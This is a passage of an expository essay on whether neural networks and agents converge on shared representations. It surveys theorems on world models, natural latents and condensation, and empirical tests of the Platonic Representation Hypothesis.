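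*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) starts from a different model of what networks learn, in which every object has a short list of attributes and a network represents the object by adding up one vector for each attribute. Networks may use different vectors and give attributes different strengths, but each network's vectors must be nearly perpendicular and the noise must be small. Suppose each object has four attributes, and strengths vary enough that two objects sharing three have a similarity anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Two objects sharing only one would then have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3. So all strong networks agree about which objects are close neighbours but may disagree about how far apart the rest are. This could explain why researchers find more agreement about neighbours than about overall distances. However, the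 model assumes that each object has the same list of attributes for every network, so it can't show that learners with different lists would converge.

### What capable agents must contain

Huh and colleagues also argue informally that fewer representations work well across many tasks than across a few, so general systems should be more alike. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved a related result about agents, which choose actions as well as make predictions.

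*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and a change might force one variable to take some value, or do so with a certain probability. The paper proves that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, one can almost always use its decisions to recover the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that affect its success. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak causal links.

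The proof relies on finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores a point for each correct prediction of rain or no rain, and the true probability of rain is q. An outsider who doesn't know q tells the agent that, with probability p, something will prevent rain. The probability of rain is then (1 − p)q, and a good agent will predict rain only while this is above one half. If the outsider raises p and the agent switches to "no rain" when p reaches 0.375, then 0.625q = 0.5, so q must be 0.8. To find out whether low air pressure causes rain, the outsider can force the pressure down and see whether the switching point moves.

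This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. (*Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses decisions that do.) Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that do act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent has to achieve goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any transition with true probability P, one can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

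|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will throw 100 balls at a hoop, and its first move commits it to scoring either at most r times or more than r times. A competent robot commits to the likelier option. If its choice switches when r is about 30, its chance of scoring on each throw is about 0.3.

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if n is 101, and at most 0.024 if n is 1,001. For a rare event with probability 0.001, the error could be almost five times that probability when n is 101, so a capable agent might never have learned that the event is possible. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals,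 which broke the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

So a robust or general agent must have learned a good deal about its environment. But both theorems take the variables or states as given. Richens and Everitt assume a set of variables that includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe every variable, and they exclude changes that would alter the set. The choice of variables determines what counts as a change to one of them. Turning down one speaker's voice changes only s₁ in a description that uses s₁ and s₂, but it changes both t₁ and t₂ in one that uses the rotated sources, which are blends of the voices. Coping with every change to a single voice is therefore a different requirement from coping with every change to a single blend.

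In the 2025 theorem, the person who applies the method supplies the list of states. Ernie and Maxi could therefore extract different models from the same robot's choices, Ernie's in terms of coins and Maxi's in terms of coins and their sums. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the true behaviour of the environment, not the agent's own picture of it, and that the agent might not use the model to plan. They also leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it could see only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

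### Machines with the same behaviour

When part of the environment is hidden, two world models can predict the same results for every possible sequence of actions and still have different hidden states. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asked whether all such models share a common core. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives an action at each step, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Merging states that behave alike can simplify a transducer. If all transducers with the same behaviour reduced to the same simplest machine, learners with the same predictions would at least have that machine in common.

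Cifuentes's counterexample needs only two actions, left and right. Whatever the actions, the output is a dollar sign followed by one random bit repeated forever. One machine produces this by tossing a single coin at the start and outputting the result at every step after the first. The other tosses a left coin and a right coin at the start, then repeatedly outputs the result of whichever coin matches the second action. An observer sees a fair random bit in either case, so no experiment can distinguish the machines.

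When the two-coin machine's left coin shows 0 and its right coin shows 1, its next output depends on the action. The one-coin machine has no state like this, since after its toss it produces the same bit whatever the action. Matching the two-coin state to any state of the one-coin machine would therefore give a completely wrong output for at least one action. Cifuentes proved that no machine with this behaviour is a common simplification of all the others, even if one tolerates any error short of a total mismatch. The machines also differ in what the action not taken would have produced. In the one-coin machine it would have produced the same bit, and in the two-coin machine it would have produced a different bit half the time. Peirce would have called this a difference of language, like the question of whether a diamond that nothing ever touched was hard.

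A common core does exist if one restricts what the machines can contain. In a predictive transducer, the hidden state holds no information about the future beyond what the past actions and outputs already give. This rules out the two-coin machine, because nobody can tell from a dollar sign that the coins differ. All predictive transducers with the same behaviour reduce to a single simplest one, which treats two histories as the same state exactly when they lead to the same forecasts. Linear transducers, which represent states as vectors and allow something like negative probabilities, also have a simplest form, unique up to a linear change of coordinates. (Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, which make separate observations independent and can be read off from each of them alone, are another attempt to say which latent variables learners should share.)

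Real networks learn from slightly different data, so Cifuentes also asked what happens when the machines' behaviour is only similar. For linear transducers whose behaviour needs finitely many dimensions, small differences in behaviour lead to proportionally small differences between the simplest machines. But the simplest forms of two predictive transducers roughly match only if their forecasts are close after every possible history, however rare. If the forecasts are almost identical overall but quite different after some very unlikely history, the simplest forms don't match even roughly.

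These results support convergence only for learners whose hidden states contain nothing beyond what their predictions require. Such learners have the same latent variables because they make the same predictions, but a network with spare capacity might contain something extra, like the second coin. Cifuentes notes that earlier experiments found predictive structure inside trained networks. None had found linear transducers there, though he thinks networks are more likely to use them.

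## When two learners' concepts can be translated

Cifuentes's two-coin machine had a hidden variable that wasn't needed for its predictions. There may be other concepts that any learner would need, in some form, to predict well. To predict a comet's path, an astronomer has to know where Jupiter is and how heavy it is, but almost nothing about its storms. An alien astronomer would need the same two facts, whatever it called them.

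The AI safety researcher John Wentworth generalised this idea in 2021 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposed that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information relevant to things far away from the system. He also thought that these summaries are roughly the things people have words for, and that a wide variety of minds would learn to use them. If he is right, learners may converge on many everyday concepts even if they never agree about fundamental physics.

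### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell turned part of this hypothesis into a theorem. It concerns two learners who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

A latent variable Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

A variable Λ mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, if someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Λ is redundant if either observation alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, the colour of a red bicycle is redundant between two patches of a photograph of its frame. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

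The main example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a fixed container. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small regions, some distance apart. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, so their average energy gives the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. Temperature is redundant because either region alone gives almost the same temperature. It also mediates, because collisions quickly scramble the other details. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region from the molecules in the other.

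### Why the translation works

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once we know Λ, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that we can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If Λ′ could still be red or blue once we know Λ, the colour we work out from X₁ would be independent of the colour we work out from X₂, so the two would sometimes differ. But they can't differ, because both equal Λ′. Λ′ must therefore have only one possible value once we know Λ.

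Suppose Alice has a natural latent and Bob has some latent variable that mediates between the same observations. Because Alice's latent is redundant, some formula can calculate it from Bob's. For instance, if Bob describes a gas by listing the velocity of every molecule in one region, anyone can use his list to calculate the gas's temperature, which is Alice's latent.

The converse also holds. The theorem requires Alice's latent variable to mediate, and if it is also guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, it must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it has to be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and a mediator that is redundant is a natural latent.

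If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each variable is a function of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If only Alice does, the translation goes one way, from Bob's variable to hers. For example, if Alice's variable is a gas's temperature and Bob's is a list of its molecules' velocities, Bob can calculate the temperature from his list, but Alice can't recover the list from the temperature. So the theorem implies that someone could define Alice's concept in Bob's terms, but it doesn't imply that Bob uses that concept.

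Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that a learner might use the natural latent. Every mediator determines the natural latent, so the natural latent contains the least information of any mediator. A learner with limited memory that has to predict one part of a gas from another would do well to store the temperature and forget the rest. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on it.

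### Approximate natural latents

Most interesting natural latents are only approximate. The conditional entropy H(Λ′ | Λ) measures how uncertain someone who knows Λ still is about Λ′, on average. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The argument about red and blue then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂),

where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the information that the observations still share given Λ. It is zero if Λ mediates exactly.

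In an example from the paper, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and records whether most of the tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses of the same coin. She starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result from the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because their two batches may have different majorities.

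By the inequality, the bias must determine the majority result to within 0.058 bits. The paper's general bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, is 0.12 bits. The majority result isn't a natural latent. Someone who knows that most of the first batch were heads doesn't know whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and that difference affects what to expect from the second batch.

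### Two bits that usually agree

Sometimes no useful natural latent exists. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. Either bit can serve as a mediator, but knowing one of them leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about the other. If Alice uses the first bit as her latent variable and Bob uses the second, neither can translate reliably.

No other choice of latent variable would be an exact natural latent either, because f₁(X₁) would always have to equal f₂(X₂). All four combinations of the bits sometimes occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) would each have to equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). The latent variable would therefore be a constant, and a constant can't mediate between bits that tend to agree. According to Wentworth and Lorell's general condition, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always matches some feature of X₂, and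 the observations are independent given that feature.

Alice and Bob had the same trouble with their bag of coins. The kind of coin mediates between two tosses, but a single toss leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind. If each observation is instead a batch of five tosses, one batch leaves only about 0.04 bits. Any model that matches Alice's predictions for all ten tosses and explains how the two batches are related must then determine the kind of coin to within about 0.09 bits. Bob's original model doesn't qualify, because its predictions differ from Alice's at the third toss.

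Learners with richer data are more likely to have concepts that can be translated between them. This supports the convergence claim, but only when the same fact appears many times in the data.

### What the learners must already share

The learners have to agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, which is a fairly modest assumption because forecasts often merge as evidence accumulates. The learners also have to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, which is a stronger assumption.

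A house has two floors, each with one lamp on the east side and one on the west. One switch controls both east lamps, another controls both west lamps, and people set the switches at random. A learner that compares the two floors can see both switch settings on either floor, so its natural latent is the pair of settings. A learner that compares the east side with the west side finds that they are independent, so its natural latent is a constant, and it needs no concept of a switch to explain how the two sides are related. Both learners can predict the lamps equally well.

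Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this problem in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of Wentworth's earlier work. They pointed out that his definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. They also objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, that several of the hypothesis's main claims had no proof, and that there were hardly any experiments. The 2025 theorem applies to two finite observations and includes error bounds, which answers the complaint about limits but not the one about variables.

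Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two observations as separated in space or time. This is a reasonable defence for learners in the physical world, where things mostly affect what is near them, so nearly any learner would have some use for distinguishing here from there. But the number of possible pairs is still enormous. One could compare any two groups of grey, three-legged dogs and find something they share, and the theorem doesn't predict which comparisons a learner will make. That may depend on the learner's purposes, as Dupré thought.

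### Water and dogs

Critics have also asked whether the theorem applies to ordinary concepts. People had a concept of water long before anyone knew water was H₂O. It seems natural to say they kept the same concept after the discovery, but their predictions changed. A chemist in 1750 wouldn't have expected an electric current to turn water into two gases.

However, the theorem requires the learners to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Let X₁ be the temperature at which a liquid freezes and X₂ the temperature at which it boils. The chemist of 1750 and a modern one could agree about both, and either temperature alone would distinguish water from the other liquids in the laboratory. Their concepts can then be translated even though they disagree about electricity.

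I think this reply works, but it preserves only part of the concept. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A concept based on freezing and boiling would apply to that liquid too. Many philosophers think "water" referred to H₂O all along, and the theorem neither supports nor refutes this.

The concept "dog" fails the redundancy condition if the parts are too small. If X₁ is the state of a single carbon atom, it contains practically no information about whether the atom belongs to a dog or a cat. The simplest reply is to use bigger parts. A scrap of skin contains the dog's DNA, and its face or bark would also identify it. But bigger parts won't work for everything. A single gear might come from a watch or a music box, and only the arrangement of the gears shows which one it is.

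One could weaken the redundancy condition to require only that people can still identify the object after any one part is removed. Gillen and Chiang call the result a weak natural latent in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026). But a dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom, so this condition leaves out much of what makes the concept robust. A better condition would require that most small random samples of the atoms are enough to identify the dog. It is harder to prove a theorem from this condition, because a sample can contain information that none of its parts contains alone. For example, any two of the three lamps in the previous section reveal whether the third is on, but one alone reveals nothing about either of the others.

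### Condensation

Natural latents also have trouble with concepts nested inside broader ones, such as "beagle" within "dog". Two beagles have more in common than a beagle and a poodle. A single latent variable that contains only what all dogs share doesn't explain why beagles are so alike, but one that also contains what beagles share can't be inferred from a poodle.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) addresses this by using many latent variables at once. Abram Demski explains the idea in a commentary also called *Condensation* (2025). Suppose visitors to an information desk can ask several questions at once. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, labels each notebook with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook whose label includes any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to keep the total length of the fetched notebooks short. If the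 notebooks on fluids and on animal populations both contain the same explanation of differential equations, the clerk has to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving the explanation to a third notebook, labeled with both subjects, would avoid this repetition.

Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Then three words are drawn at random, each from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes one bit and each of the three words takes one more, for a total of four. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three ways of filing this information.

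| Question | Least possible | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Filing the topic under all three words achieves the lowest possible cost for every question. Eisenstat calls a system that does this a perfect condensation. He proved that if two systems are perfect condensations for the same questions, then for any set of those questions, the notebooks whose labels include all of them together contain exactly the same information in both systems. The two systems may divide that information between notebooks differently. He also proved an approximate version for systems close to the lowest cost.

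A perfect condensation requires, among other things, that the answer to any one question reveal the contents of every notebook labelled with that question and at least one other. This condition is much like redundancy and fails in the same cases, such as the two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. If the clerk files them separately, answering a visitor who asks about both takes 2 bits instead of 1.47. If the clerk files the first bit under both questions, answering a visitor who asks only about the second takes 1.47 bits instead of 1.

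Gillen and Chiang showed how to turn an approximate natural latent into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a weak natural latent for any group of observations, and an ordinary one if the group contains no smaller clusters. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's. In their example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two pairs. A good condensation has separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair and the shape that all the clusters share.

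Demski notes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that both theories start from agreement about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive agreement about more abstract concepts. In condensation, these variables are the questions. A cook and a botanist who ask different questions about onions could therefore both have perfect condensations and still use different concepts. According to Demski, Eisenstat doubts that there is a universally correct way to represent the world. His mathematics picks out a correct set of concepts, up to translation, but only for a given list of questions.

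Demski also points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed. A notebook with the rules of chess contains enough information to determine the best move in any position, but no real clerk could work it out. A learner with limited computing power might need concepts like "pinned piece" that the theory gives it no reason to have.

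*Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) considers less exact matches. Suppose a share price goes up or down at random each day, and two analysts summarise its history by recording the price on a few dates and filling in dates between them. If they choose different dates, no entry in one record corresponds to a single entry in the other, but either analyst could estimate any of the other's entries from a few of their own. This is still a kind of translation, though weaker than having the same concepts. The post calls its simplest example of a near-perfect condensation, which involves sums of dice rolls, somewhat artificial and asks for better ones.

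### A first test on language models

Kirchner tried to calculate Eisenstat's score for concepts inside real networks, and believed that nobody had done so before. He used a small language model he trained himself and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. He extracted candidate concepts from their internal vectors in different ways. A sparse autoencoder finds directions of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. He also used random directions for comparison.

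In artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the first eight words of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did best on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The sparse autoencoder had split that one concept into many small ones, such as "the first word is gym". On random passages from the web, no method found much that the word positions had in common.

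These results suggest that the score measures something real, since the planted concepts scored better even though the score used no information about what they were. They are not yet evidence that learners converge, because Kirchner didn't test whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts. He suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they learn. Few people are available to do this kind of work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

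## How similar the representations of trained networks are

Kirchner scored the concepts in one network at a time. Many more researchers have checked whether different networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Much of this work tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' conjecture that networks are converging on one model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

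Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training method and data. The models that did best on a range of visual tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while the weak models varied much more. The researchers then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

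This is surprising, since the language models had never processed a picture. But the best score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether that is high depends on how the score works.

### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score starts by finding each input's k closest neighbours in each of the two networks. It is the average share of these neighbours that the networks have in common:

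score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs, and Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in networks A and B.

Suppose there are five pictures with captions, and k is 2. The vision model groups things mostly by colour, and the language model mostly by kind.

| Input | Vision model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
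| Fire engine | tomato, strawberry | taxi, tomato | 0.5 |
| Taxi | lemon, fire engine | fire engine, lemon | 1 |
| Tomato | strawberry, fire engine | strawberry, lemon | 0.5 |
| Lemon | taxi, strawberry | tomato, strawberry | 0.5 |
| Strawberry | tomato, fire engine | tomato, lemon | 0.5 |

The score is 0.6, but two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average by chance, because each input has only four possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

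Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions and set k to 10, so the chance level was about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that the ten nearest neighbours of a picture and those of its caption had 1.6 items in common on average. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours don't match. Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

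### Why networks might become more alike

Two of the three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed are training on many tasks and network size. They argued that few representations work for many tasks at once, so networks trained on many tasks are more likely to form similar ones. They also argued that if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to form it.

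A large network can also form a greater number of strange representations, so capacity alone wouldn't make networks alike. The hypothesis therefore also relies on a simplicity bias. Deep networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and larger ones are hypothesized to do so more strongly. Several large networks might then settle on the simplest solution.

These are reasonable proposals, but the experiments mostly show that similarity rises with ability, which any of the three could explain.

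The researchers also gave an example of what networks trained on different data could share. They worked out how similar colours are from which colours occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with the colour similarities in language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

### Scores that rise with size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores are higher for larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One of these scores is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' whole kernels, their tables of similarities between inputs. After subtracting each network's average vector, let Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ be the similarity of inputs i and j in the two networks. Then

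CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Unrelated networks can score well above 0, because every input is similar to itself in both tables.

Suppose two networks produce pure noise, giving each of 1,024 inputs a vector of 1,024 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In both networks, an input's similarity to itself is about 1,024. Its similarity to any other input is typically about 32 in size and as likely to be negative as positive. In the numerator of the formula, the products for different inputs mostly cancel out, and the 1,024 self-similarities contribute about 1,024³. In the denominator, the similarities are squared, so nothing cancels and the different inputs add about another 1,024³. CKA is therefore about one half.

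For noise vectors with d numbers each, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With 100 numbers per vector instead of 1,024, it would be about 0.09. So a wider network, whose vectors contain more numbers, can look more similar to others just because of its width. The nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids this problem, since an input doesn't count as its own neighbour and the chance level depends only on k and n.

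Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with two layers each allow four comparisons, but two with 128 layers each allow 16,384. If the comparisons were independent and had normally distributed random errors, the best of four would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 would be about four standard deviations above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks are still more likely to produce a high best score by chance.

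Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They kept the pictures in order, reassigned the captions at random and calculated the score again. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth, they applied each shuffle to every layer and took the best match again, so that the threshold included the advantage of searching.

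They applied this to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 pictures and captions as before. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, a fine-tuned version of CLIP and models trained on the ImageNet-21K collection of labelled pictures. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
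|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another comparison of overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall structure therefore came from the size of the networks. But a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, so Gröger and colleagues seem to overstate their result where they say that the trend disappears. They also found that different networks give an input the same neighbours but place them at different distances.

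They proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, since two networks with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbourhoods. It fits Bangachev and colleagues' model, in which strong networks have the same close neighbours but can differ in the rest of their structure.

### Fifteen million pictures

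Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that the surviving agreement was really local. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a given picture may not be very similar to it, whereas in a set of 15 million they could be near duplicates. A vision model and a language model might therefore match pictures to the same neighbours in the smaller set only because it contains no closer ones.

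They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2 with a version of OpenLLaMA that has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 pairs | Score with 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The chance level also falls, to less than one in a million for ten neighbours, so 0.008 is still far above chance. But at that score, only about one picture in twelve shares a neighbour with its caption. The researchers illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the two networks find good but different matches. The vision model finds another car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

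Agreement between two networks of the same type fell far less in the larger collections. Pairs such as a small and a large OpenLLaMA model, or DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So the representations of two networks can match in fine detail, and the score can detect such matches.

When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was 1 per cent of the collection instead of fixed, the agreement between pictures and text was stable across collection sizes. In a collection of 15 million, this means comparing each picture's 150,000 nearest neighbours with its caption's. Agreement across that many neighbours shows that both models separate cars from cathedrals, but not that they arrange the cars in the same way.

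Koepke and colleagues argue that what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement was agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent of the sample. They think the local agreement, which survived calibration, and the global agreement, which did not, reflect the same coarse overlap.

Gröger and colleagues use "local" to refer to a network's lists of neighbours rather than its full table of similarities, while Koepke and colleagues use it to mean fine detail. Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement between these lists survives calibration still stands. But the larger collections are good evidence that vision and language models don't agree on fine detail, so a reader shouldn't take the Aristotelian hypothesis to mean that they do.

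### Longer captions

Perhaps the models disagree about detail because captions leave so much out. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increased the agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this further with pictures from ImageNet and generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved at first but leveled off once the captions reached 100 to 250 words.

The researchers compared models using CKA and a second score, which ranks all pairs of inputs by similarity in each model and correlates the two rankings. On CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models. On the ranking score, the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. The scores differ because CKA mostly reflects a few main directions in which the vectors vary. The ranking score was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the top three directions and fell to 0.55 when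 they included the rest.

They concluded that the two kinds of model agree on the broad layout but organise the details differently. But when they compared only pictures of the same category, the ranking score reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision models' level, a higher share than for all the pictures together. The disagreement therefore can't all be about fine distinctions within categories.

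Grouping words by topic may also be more common across language models than grouping them by meaning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models. Three reliably grouped concepts on related topics, such as "doctor" and "hospital", but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms that look different, such as "doctor" and "physician". The paper suggests that much of the similarity comes from which words occur together in the training text. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models using a score that depends on which model one starts from, and reports that models of other kinds of data converge towards language models more than the reverse.

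### Whether the trend continues

If language models keep becoming more like vision models as they get stronger, scores that are low today might eventually be high. Koepke and colleagues tested whether this trend holds, using 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases, and the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a trend line to the older models' scores and checked whether it predicted the scores of newer ones.

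On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average score would have, because that agreement had levelled off. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by common-sense sentence completion or by how well a model predicts text. These tests are close to what language models are trained to do, but recent models already do so well on them that differences are hard to detect.

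The researchers kept the vision model fixed, although they repeated the test with larger versions of DINOv2. This experiment wouldn't show whether vision models also have to improve before the scores can rise.

### Translating without a dictionary

Networks that process the same type of data can have much more similar representations. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a system that translates one network's text embeddings, the vectors it assigns to pieces of text, into another's. It does this without any examples of which vectors correspond.

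Matching two networks' vectors without paired examples is like matching two maps of the same islands without place names, which is possible if the coastline is irregular enough. Vec2vec converts both networks' vectors into a shared space and then into either network's format. It is trained partly to recover the original vector after translating it into the other format and back.

In one test, the researchers translated vectors from one network into the format of another, called GTR, and looked for the right match among 8,192 texts. The closest vector was the correct one 99 per cent of the time. Without translation, the correct vector ranked about halfway down the list by closeness on average, as it would by chance. A standard method of matching two sets of points without known pairs almost never ranked the correct vector first.

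This is strong evidence that the two networks' representations of these texts had the same detailed structure. It is also a better result than Dhimoila and colleagues' work would suggest, since they found that matching overall distributions doesn't reliably match individual inputs. But vec2vec's test texts came from the same collection as its training texts, and both networks were trained on human writing. So the result shows that two networks trained on similar text can end up with translatable representations, which is less surprising than agreement between a network trained on text and one trained on images.

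### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models provide a different test, because a text code for a molecule, such as CCO for ethanol, can contain nearly the same information as a list of its atoms' positions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Among these, Orb, UMA and MACE use atomic positions, Molformer and ChemBERTa use text codes, and ESM2 uses protein sequences.

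Models using text codes and models using atomic positions agreed with each other more than the best pairs of vision and language models do. Agreement between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong. Even general language models, such as Qwen3 and GPT OSS, represented text codes similarly to the chemistry models. This supports the idea that networks agree more when their inputs contain the same information.

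Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. One exception was a version of MACE that predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of the other accurate models. It did worse than Orb on a more varied set of molecules, so its unusual representations may have suited only a narrow range of problems.

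The training data also had a large effect. On familiar materials, two models of different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than two models of the same design trained on different data.

Nearly all of the models trained on materials made poor predictions when tested on large molecules unlike anything in their training data. Yet their representations contained almost the same information, because they all left out the same important features. Someone who measured only how similar the representations were might have concluded that the models had converged on the truth.

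### Predicting what happens next

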